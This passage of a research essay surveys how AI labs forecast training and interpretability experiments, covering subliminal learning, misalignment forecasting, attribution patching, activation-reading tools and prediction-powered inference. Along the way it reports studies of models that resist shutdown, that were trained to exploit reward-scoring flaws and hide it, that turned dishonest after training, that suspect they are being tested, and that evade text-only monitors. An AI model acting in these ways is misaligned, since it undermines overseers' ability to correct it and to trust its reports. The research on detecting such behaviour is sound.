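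*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, reports an effect that nobody could find by reading the data. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

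The paper explains this with a short proof. Suppose the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, and the teacher's parameters have since changed by a small amount Δ. If J describes how the outputs change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step toward those outputs moves the student's parameters by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is the same multiple of |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So copying any of the teacher's outputs, even if they are only numbers, moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it was.

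A forecaster that reads only the lists of numbers cannot predict that the student will come to prefer owls. One that also knows where the lists came from, and has learned about this effect from earlier research, could predict that some trait will pass to the student. A record of which model wrote each training reply may therefore be as useful to the company's predictor as the reply itself.

Similar surprises happen in commercial training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach the model business skills had made it more dishonest.

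### Forecasting misalignment from the data

Two groups have tested whether AI can predict such side effects before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy. A forecaster sees examples from the dataset and a description of the model, then gives the probability that training will increase a given kind of misbehavior. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training causes in the same model.

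The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehavior increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Leading models given only a prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Asking a model to forecast how training would affect its own behavior gave a lower score, 0.448.

The researchers got better results by splitting up the problem. One model investigates the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second model rates how strongly the data push toward the misbehavior in question, and toward misbehavior of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these two ratings with how often that misbehavior usually increases and how often the model already shows it.

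In the table below, the squared error measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the actual outcomes, so lower is better. About 22 percent of the test cases showed an increase, so someone who always answered 22 percent would have an error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Split-up method | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
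| Open model Inkling, fine-tuned on known outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Always 22 percent | 0.500 | 0.172 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were worse than always answering 22 percent. A lab could use it to decide which datasets to inspect first, but shouldn't use its probabilities to calculate expected information gain. The split-up method's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. The method had learned from 12 weaker models and was tested on five stronger ones with new datasets, which is the situation a lab faces when it trains a new model.

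Its formula relied almost entirely on the rating for misbehavior of any kind. This fits the persona-vector result that directions for different traits partly predict one another. The method may therefore be better at recognizing bad data than at predicting the data's effects.

Another limit is that Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real chat dataset improved the resulting models' performance on these questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the added misalignment fell from 0.13 to 0.09 after filtering, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance.

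### Guessing which side effect

Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose side effects would be hard to guess. They used an automated search to write datasets of about 150 examples, fine-tune a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each, and keep those that looked ordinary but changed the model's behavior. They found 6,575 datasets that each produce one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

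The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. Many datasets cause several behaviors, so the table gives two scores. The last row gives the scores for always answering that the model will resist shutdown, which is right for 67 percent of the datasets.

| Guesser | Named any behavior the data caused | Named the intended behavior |
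|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |

By the looser measure, the researchers did slightly worse than this fixed answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than both, although when it missed the intended behavior it usually answered "resists shutdown" too. Its lead over the researchers is larger on the stricter measure, which is more informative. But neither score shows how well anyone would do with ordinary data, because the search had favored datasets that language models found hard to predict, and the researchers picked the 64 to cover a range of difficulty, partly using GPT-5.6 Sol's guesses.

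GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than in the other study, where it scored close to chance, but the tasks were different. Here, it only had to pick one of eight behaviors, given that each dataset caused at least one of them. In the other study, it had to judge whether a given behavior would increase, and usually the answer was no. A lab with a new dataset would need the model to do the second task.

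In both studies, the researchers produced the outcomes themselves, so the forecasting models couldn't have read the answers during training. But the models had probably read about emergent misalignment, which had been known for more than a year, and neither study tests whether a model could have predicted that discovery. Wen and colleagues' comparisons of research ideas included papers newer than their main model's training data, but those papers covered AI research in general.

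### The value of a wrong forecast

These surprises suggest an objection to replacing experiments with forecasts. The most valuable experiments may be the ones a forecaster gets wrong, and a lab that skips a run whenever the forecast is confident would skip those. For example, emergent misalignment led to new theories about how models take on personas, and Ye and colleagues report that the side effect in Opus 4.7 helped Anthropic improve the training of Opus 4.8.

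A surprising result isn't always useful. A forecaster will be wrong about half the time on Test C, the greeting check, but nobody learns anything about flattery from it. Some surprising results also don't replicate. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on their datasets, 84 percent of the datasets with side effects that AI judges had predicted produced the effect in all five, compared with only 53 percent of those that every judge had missed. Some datasets didn't produce their effect again even in the same model. A lab should repeat the run before treating a failed forecast as a discovery.

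Defenders of forecasting can reply that a calibrated forecaster would at least be uncertain about such experiments. If it gave the insecure-code dataset a 30 percent chance of causing broad misalignment, the result would have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the lab would have a good reason to run the experiment. Some evidence supports this reply. The researchers who guessed side effects were right more often when they felt more confident, and the split-up method's probabilities were roughly calibrated.

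But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without identifying the surprising cases, for example by answering 22 percent for every case in the first study. When an effect is rare, even a good forecaster may have to give it a low probability. If 1,000 datasets each have a 2 percent chance of causing broad misalignment, about 20 of them will. The entropy of each result is only 0.14 bits, so a ranking by expected information gain would put all 1,000 below Test A, which is expected to yield 0.531 bits.

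The reply also assumes that somebody asks the right question. A company that fine-tunes a model on drawing lessons might ask how likely flattery is, but probably not how likely the model is to claim to live in the 19th century. When Ye and colleagues had an AI judge come up with four possible side effects, none of the four matched the real one for 19 percent of the datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause misbehavior of any kind, which would avoid the need to name it but give researchers less idea of what to look for.

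A real run also leaves behind a model. If the company trains the new copy to find out whether it flatters, someone can later ask that copy about medicine, politics or the current year. A forecast that the copy will flatter with a probability of 0.38 covers only flattery. The company would therefore lose least if it used forecasts for variations on data it has already tried, such as dropping one lesson or changing the share of praise, and still trained at least one copy on each new kind of data.

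## Can interpretability research do without intervening on the model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal calculations. In many of their experiments, they intervene on a trained model by changing values inside it. One intervention can take less than a second, whereas a training run such as Test A takes hours or days, so predicting the result of a single intervention saves very little time. But a large model computes billions of these values, and changing them all one by one is impractical.

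### Swapping one value between two runs

The standard intervention is activation patching. Suppose researchers want to know which parts of the flattering model react to the fact that the user wrote the plan it is judging. They prepare two questions that differ in one word: "I wrote this business plan. Is it good?" and "She wrote this business plan. Is it good?" With made-up numbers, the experiment goes like this:

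1. They run the model on the "I" question and record the probability that its reply starts with "Yes", which is 0.80.
2. They run it on the "She" question, where the probability is 0.30, and save all the internal values.
3. They run the "I" question again, but overwrite one internal value with the one saved from the "She" run. The rest of the model carries on from there as usual.
4. They measure the change. If the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.55, the swap has an effect of −0.25, half of the difference between the two questions.

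Each swap replaces the value of one component at one position in the text. A component can be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one word to another. Researchers repeat the swap with other components and with many pairs of questions, because any one pair may be unusual.

The number of swaps grows quickly. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one text of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. If each swap took half a second, one machine would need about 43 years to try them all on one pair of texts.

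### Estimating every swap at once

Attribution patching estimates the same effects much faster. It assumes that the output changes in a straight line as a component's value changes:

estimated effect = (value from the other run − current value) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes when the value changes slightly. If the current value is 2, the other run's value is 5 and the slope is −0.1, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × −0.1 = −0.3. A backward pass, the calculation developers use to adjust a model during training, gives the slopes for all components at once, so researchers need only one ordinary run, or forward pass, for each text and one backward pass. Influence methods make a similar approximation to estimate the effect of removing a training example.

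A slope describes small changes, but a swap can be large. Suppose the output depends on a component's value a as follows:

f(a) = max(0, a − 1)

The output stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises with it. At a = 0.5 the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of setting a to 3 is 2.5 × 0 = 0, but the true effect is f(3) − f(0.5) = 2. At a = 3 the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of setting a to 0.5 is −2.5, which is closer to the true effect of −2 but still wrong.

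One remedy, integrated gradients, is to average the slope at several points along the way. At 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying their average, 0.8, by 2.5 gives the correct effect of 2. This takes about five times as many backward passes, and in a real model the answer is usually still approximate.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found two common reasons why attribution patching missed important components. One is the flat-slope problem, which is especially bad in attention heads. The weight that a head gives to a word lies between 0 and 1, and near either end it hardly responds to small changes. Suppose the weight follows the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) and a swap moves s from 8 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, from almost 1 to 0.12, but estimating from the slope at s = 8 gives a fall of only about 0.003. They fix this by recalculating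 the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every head takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a ninth would make the total look like zero. In two of the worst misses in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the direct effect was more than 5 times the total in one case and more than 12 times in the other. To reduce this problem, the researchers recalculate the estimates once for each layer, blocking the slopes that pass through that layer. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, so opposite effects are less likely to cancel. This needs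 one backward pass per layer.

In their tests, ordinary attribution patching beat every other shortcut they tried, and AtP\*, the version with both fixes, did better still. They use the estimates only to decide which swaps to carry out first. Those swaps expose any overestimates, but components with low estimates stay untested.

To check for important components they have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components. Suppose there are 50 groups, each containing a tenth of these components. If one important component is left, the chance that none of the groups includes it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 1 in 200. So if none of the 50 patches has much effect, there is probably no important component left, unless others in the same groups cancelled its effect.

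### Asking a language model to forecast the swap

Attribution patching uses calculus to forecast the effect of swapping a model's activations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make the same kind of forecast. They used unfinished sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", and the replacement activations came from sentences such as "Rome is the capital of". The forecaster received the original sentence, the location of the swap and the new activations. It had to say whether the swap would change the model's answer, and to what.

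The researchers studied Qwen3-8B. They ran real swaps to get the correct answers, then fine-tuned two forecasters on those answers. One of the forecasters was a copy of Qwen3-8B.

| Forecaster | Does the answer change? (score out of 100) | Whole result exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 80 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 74 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning | 24 | 5% |

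The researchers chose the swaps so that about half changed the answer. A forecaster that always predicted no change could get roughly half of the whole results right, so 54 percent looks weak and 64 percent modest. The first column, which averages the scores for changed and unchanged answers, is more encouraging because always predicting no change would score only about 33.

The fine-tuned copy did better at forecasting the effect of changing the input. Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to multiple-choice questions and asked whether removing it would change the model's answer. The copy predicted 83 percent of the results exactly, compared with 58 percent for Llama. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although about half of the answers changed. So without such fine-tuning, a model's account of whether a hint influenced it is poor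 evidence.

Llama's results are more relevant to a non-agentic predictor, because a lab would build the predictor separately from the models it studies. A lab that suspects a model of hiding something may also not want to rely on a copy of that model to explain the original. Li and colleagues recommend checking such forecasts with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

These forecasts don't save computation either. The forecaster is as large as the model under study, and someone has to run that model on the second sentence to get the activations. Carrying out the swap then takes only one more forward pass, about as much computation as asking for the forecast. The study also used small models and simple facts, so it doesn't show how well a leading AI model could forecast the result of an intervention on something like flattery.

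### Translating activations into words

Other tools describe what a model's activations contain without changing them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models ("oracles") to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one test, they trained a model to play Taboo, helping the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle could name both the secret word and the model's goal from the activations. Even oracles with narrow training often worked on unfamiliar tasks, and more varied training improved them.

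A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle has found anything hidden. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. The Taboo test partly avoids this because the secret word never appears in the text, though a good reader might guess it from the hints. The paper also finds faults in the usual training data and proposes using better conversations, along with activations from several layers and positions at once.

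When Anthropic trained its own oracles, rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10 percent. One oracle received activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks and made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Anthropic's simple training method and single narrow set of questions probably made these problems worse.

Those oracles were a side project in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main tool works without a question and uses two language models, one that turns an activation into a short text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the first model when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the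 originals.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second model could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

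The tool helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

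In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its replies, and to hide this. Agents with the tool could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably managed. But when the researchers trained the tool on a later layer of the same model, its descriptions never mentioned the scoring system. Something missing from the tool's descriptions may therefore still be present elsewhere in the model.

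### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the text at "a substantial rate", which more training didn't reduce. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool produced a description naming a particular source the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring words.

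The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking. They therefore tested indirectly whether the tool can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs of suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned suspicion in writing. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

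The tool also missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. In a test where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected suspicion. The researchers applied the tool to only 50 tokens of each long transcript, but even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention that suspicion. The researchers warn that a detection rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a predictor can't use them as probabilities.

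By December 2026, these tools had become central to Anthropic's work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that new models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that only read their text may miss more.

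Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating activations into text. According to Lindsey, though, such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They can help investigators find a problem, but a lab shouldn't treat a reassuring description as proof that a model is safe.

### Why a true description may not name a cause

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose it stores the same number in two places, a and b, and computes its output as 2 × a. Anyone who reads b can predict the output perfectly, and the description "b contains the number that determines the output" is true. But changing b doesn't affect the output, while changing a does.

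The same could happen with the flattering model. It may represent every user's mood but flatter only because of the praise in its training data. A tool could then correctly detect that the activations represent the user as a nervous beginner, and researchers could wrongly conclude that this causes the flattery. To test this, they could replace the "nervous beginner" activations with ones from a conversation with a confident expert. If the model flatters just as much, the original activations were probably not the cause. Persona vectors, the activation directions associated with traits, need the same kind of test.

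Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such tests by editing the descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. When they replaced the whole activation instead, nothing changed. The description was therefore partly right about the plan, but the plan probably didn't depend only on that activation.

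A second test gives better evidence because the edited words didn't include the answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. The original behavior was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

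Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a model's output is the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. An intervention can also push a model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Activation patching reduces this risk because the new value comes from a real run, but its combination with the other values may still be unnatural.

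In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because they tested many places in the brain without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce.

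Researchers who patch a million components face the same problem. If each irrelevant component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeming important on the chosen questions, about 100 will seem important by accident. The researchers can repeat the most promising patches on new questions, and run the whole analysis on a random network to see whether components seem important there too. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative and reporting how uncertain it is.

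### What a forecast would save

At TasteVal's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a half-second swap costs about 0.03 cents. Having a language model write even a short paragraph of reasoning about the result would probably cost more. Using written descriptions of activations instead of swaps wouldn't save much computation either. The tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as patching a text of that length. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training the tool took 576 GPU-hours (16 H100 chips for a day and a half).

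Trying every swap becomes expensive when researchers have to choose among many. In the Chinchilla example, trying all 2.7 billion would cost about $940,000 for one pair of texts. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every swap with two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so the total is about four forward passes. Researchers could then carry out the 1,000 swaps with the largest estimated effects in a little over eight minutes, for about 35 cents.

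Other clues can narrow the list further. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe early work on predicting which features (activation patterns with a recognizable meaning) will steer a model's behavior. They base their predictions on each feature's connections to later parts of the model. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

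None of these methods ranks swaps by expected information gain, because they don't give a separate forecast under each explanation. A component that handles the word "Yes" in every reply may rank high, even though swapping its value has the same effect whether praise or forgetting caused the flattery. A predictor that can read the explanations might supply those forecasts.

Some interventions also take much longer than half a second. In the earlier example, Test B, which suppresses the pattern for praise, takes about one GPU-hour because the model has to write full replies to many business plans and a grader has to judge them. That is only a hundredth of the compute Test A needs, so the company gains little by forecasting Test B instead of running it. If it had 10,000 patterns to suppress, though, testing them all would take as much compute as 100 training runs, and forecasts could help it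 choose the first 50 to test.

Forecasts could help most with combinations of components. Researchers may have to test pairs to find backups like a and b, where changing either one alone has no effect. Ordinary attribution patching can miss these because it estimates the effect of each change separately. But a million components form about 500 billion pairs, and testing them all at half a second each would take one machine almost 8,000 years.

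A lab could train a predictor for this purpose on swaps it has already carried out. At half a second each, 100,000 swaps would take about 14 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of the time one run of Test A takes. Li and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples to train their forecasters, so a shortage of past interventions to train on is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

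## When is a forecast good enough to skip the experiment?

A forecast can save far more on a training run than on a single intervention, but a company with a forecast must still decide whether to pay for the run. The rule in decision theory is to run the experiment if the expected value of its information exceeds its cost.

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, calculated how much it would be worth to a construction company to learn its rivals' lowest bid before bidding for a contract. The knowledge is worth money only because the company can change its own bid. By the same reasoning, a training run has no value for a decision that its result could not change.

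### What a run is worth

Suppose the company with the flattering model is considering a change to its training recipe. The predictor gives a 0.9 probability that the change helps and a 0.1 probability that it does harm. Helping would be worth $10,000, and harm would cost $20,000. Without a test, the company should adopt the change, because the average result is a gain of 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $7,000. If it could learn the true effect beforehand, it would adopt the change only when it helps, for an average gain of 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $9,000 − $7,000 = $2,000.

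If the harm were 200 instead, adopting the change without a test would average 9 − 20 = −11, so the company should leave its recipe alone and get 0. With perfect information it would again average 9, so the information is worth 9. If a run costs 5, the company should skip it when the harm is 20 and pay for it when the harm is 200, even though the forecast is 0.9 both times. Expected information gain is 0.469 bits in both cases because it doesn't depend on the stakes.

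If p is the probability that the change helps, the calculation simplifies to:

value of perfect information = the smaller of p × gain and (1 − p) × harm

The greater the possible harm, the more confident a forecast has to be for the company to adopt the change without a test. If a run costs 1, p must be above 0.95 when the harm is 20 and above 0.995 when the harm is 200. The company can drop the change without a test if p is below 0.1. When p is 0.9, raising the harm beyond 90 doesn't make the run more valuable, because the company would already keep its current recipe without a test.

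Real experiments rarely give perfect information. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019) treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a study can be worth, and calculates an "expected value of sample information" for a study of a given design. Subtracting the cost of the study gives its expected net benefit. The table applies this calculation to a run that sometimes gives the wrong result.

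| How often the run is right | Value if the harm is 20 | Value if the harm is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 0 | 3.2 |

The figure is zero because the company would adopt the change after either result. A run that is right 80 percent of the time does provide information, but even after a bad result, the change would still have a 69 percent chance of helping, which is enough to justify adopting it when the harm is only 20.

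The rule requires costs and benefits to be measured on the same scale. This is awkward for research, because someone who wants to know why a model flatters users may have no decision that depends on the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the decision maker state a price for precision, such as the amount they would pay to halve the variance of an estimate. That price is a judgment, and two labs could reasonably set it very differently.

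Wang and colleagues point out that users should weigh any savings from forecasts against the computing used to produce the experimental records, which in their case would have been enough for about 1,700 runs the size of Test A. A lab that has kept the results of its old experiments has already done most of this computing.

### Many forecasts and a few real runs

A lab can also replace some runs with forecasts and keep others. Suppose it lets customers fine-tune its chat model on their own data. It has 10,000 customer datasets and wants to know the average share of flattering replies after fine-tuning. Training 10,000 copies is too expensive, and an average of 10,000 forecasts could be far off if the forecaster is consistently biased.

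Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine the two. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

1. The company picks 100 datasets at random and trains a copy on each.
2. The forecaster predicts the share of flattering replies for all 10,000 datasets. For the 9,900 without a real run, the forecasts average 12 percent.
3. For the 100 with a real run, the forecasts average 11 percent but the measured shares average 14 percent. The forecasts are 3 points too low.
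4. The company adds the 3 points to the 12 percent and gets an estimate of 15 percent.

In general:

estimate = average forecast + average of (measured result − forecast) over the real runs

The method requires no assumption about how good the forecaster is. A consistent bias cancels out, and erratic forecasts only make the estimate less precise.

To see how much the forecasts help, let Y be the measured result for a dataset and f the forecast. With n real runs and no forecasts, the variance of the estimated average is Var(Y) / n. With N forecasts for other datasets, it becomes

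Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

The first term almost vanishes if N is large. What remains depends on how much the forecast errors vary compared with the results themselves. A later version of the method, PPI++, improves on this by multiplying every forecast by a number λ:

Var(Y − λf) = Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f) + λ² × Var(f)

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f). It then equals Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and results.

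Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of small machine learning experiments had a squared correlation of 0.49 with the actual results. Adding many forecasts of that quality reduces the variance of the estimate to 0.51 of its former size, so 100 real runs give as precise an estimate as about 196 runs (100 / 0.51) would without forecasts. The margin of error shrinks by only 29 percent, because it is proportional to the square root of the variance.

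The best λ for those forecasts is about 0.8, the same factor that corrects Opus 5.5's tendency to overestimate changes. Without this factor, the 100 runs would give an estimate as precise as about 186 runs without forecasts. The gain depends much more on the kind of experiment than on λ, as the squared correlations from the same study show.

| Forecasts | Squared correlation | 100 real runs do the work of |
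|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, its worst task | 0.02 | 102 |
| Opus 5.5, dog breeds | 0.39 | 164 |
| Opus 5.5, all tasks | 0.49 | 196 |
| Opus 5.5, toxic comments | 0.94 | 1,667 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a rule for planning a study. The number of real measurements needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between forecasts and results, so a squared correlation of 0.49 reduces it by about 49 percent. Adding more forecasts can't increase the reduction beyond this limit, and neither can any other unbiased method when forecasts and results are both yes-or-no answers.

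The formula is also too optimistic when there are very few real runs, because the company has to estimate λ from them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for bell-curve data that the forecasts help only if their correlation with the results exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of real runs. The correlation must be above 0.35 with ten real runs and above 0.5 with six.

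### Human grades and machine grades

So far, most uses of the method with language models replace human grading rather than training runs. The company could have people grade 100 of the model's replies for flattery, have an AI grader grade 10,000 more, and use the AI grader's errors on the first 100 to correct its average score.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that the savings in human grading are small for the newest models. If the grader agrees with the true scores no more often than the graded model does its task correctly, the squared correlation between the machine grades and the true scores is at most 0.5. Adding machine grades then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human grades. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, larger savings were rare and came when strong models graded much weaker ones.

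A grader can agree with people often and still be useless. If 90 percent of the company's replies are honest, a grader that marks every reply as honest will agree with people 90 percent of the time and contribute nothing to the estimate. Dorner and colleagues allow for larger savings where grading is much easier than the task. Flattery may be such a case, since it is probably easier to notice that a reply praises a bad business plan than to write a good critique of it.

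Their limit of two doesn't apply directly to forecasts of training runs, where nobody compares the forecaster's skill with the trained model's in this way. But it does apply to the grading inside those runs, so a lab that uses an AI grader for its "real" results may have fewer trustworthy results than it thinks.

### Which runs have to be real

The real runs must be a random sample of all the cases the company wants to know about. Otherwise the forecast errors on those cases don't represent the errors on the rest, and the correction can be wrong by any amount. If the company ran only the 100 datasets its ranking rated most promising, for example, weighting the results couldn't repair the estimate, because the other datasets had no chance of selection. Most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people measure, according to *Prediction-Powered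 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions relax this assumption.

Song and colleagues also require that the forecaster has not learned from the runs researchers use to correct it, and that it has the same complete inputs for every case. They warn that researchers cannot fully test from the data whether the sample is representative or the forecaster is independent, so the study's design has to ensure both.

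A lab is well placed to do this because it can pick the datasets with a random number generator. It then has to count every run it picked. If messy datasets make training crash and the lab drops those runs, the remaining runs no longer represent all 10,000, and even a plain average of the real results is biased.

Independence is easier to violate by accident. Forecasts improve when the forecaster has experimental records, so someone might add the 100 new results to the records and then ask for all 10,000 forecasts. The forecaster would get those 100 almost exactly right, so the correction would be close to zero and any bias in the other 9,900 forecasts would remain. Song and colleagues show with housing prices that such reuse makes the margins of error too narrow. One remedy is to split the 100 runs into five groups of 20 and forecast each group using only the records from the other four.

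### Why the method misses rare failures

The correction works for averages because most real runs contribute something to it, but almost none do when the failure is rare. Suppose one customer dataset in 1,000 produces a model that tells users to stop taking their medicine. The chance that 100 random runs include no such dataset is about 90 percent, and with 196 runs it is still 82 percent.

The correction can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose the forecaster correctly gives every dataset a 0.001 chance of this failure. If none of the 100 runs fails, the forecasts look 0.001 too high and the corrected estimate is 0. If one run fails, the corrected estimate is 0.01, ten times the true rate. And even with an accurate average of 0.001, the company wouldn't know which ten of its 10,000 datasets to remove.

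Researchers have better tools for rare failures in a model that already exists. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its replies and continue more often from the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal activations. This is a better way to find a one-in-a-million reply than asking the same question a million times. To avoid inflating the estimate, they give each continuation less weight when several start from the same beginning.

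*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies searches guided by a stand-in score and finds that a score that misses some failures does more damage than one that raises false alarms. For example, a search for flattery that looks only for words of praise would find "What a brilliant plan!" but miss a polite reply that leaves out the plan's fatal flaw, so the estimated rate of flattery would be too low.

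These methods reduce the number of questions the company must ask a finished model, but not the number of training runs, because it must train a model before it can search for the model's rare replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes its own goal, estimating the probability of one specified event, from forecasting when rare failures might emerge at scale. Working out which of 10,000 untrained models will fail is closer to that kind of forecasting, and each real data point requires a full training run.

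### Checking the forecaster

The decision rule assumes that when the forecast gives a change to the training recipe a 0.9 probability of helping, such changes do help 90 percent of the time. Suppose they help only 80 percent of the time, and the harm is 20 when they don't. Perfect information is then worth 4, but a company that trusts the forecast would value it at 2 and wrongly skip a run that costs 3.

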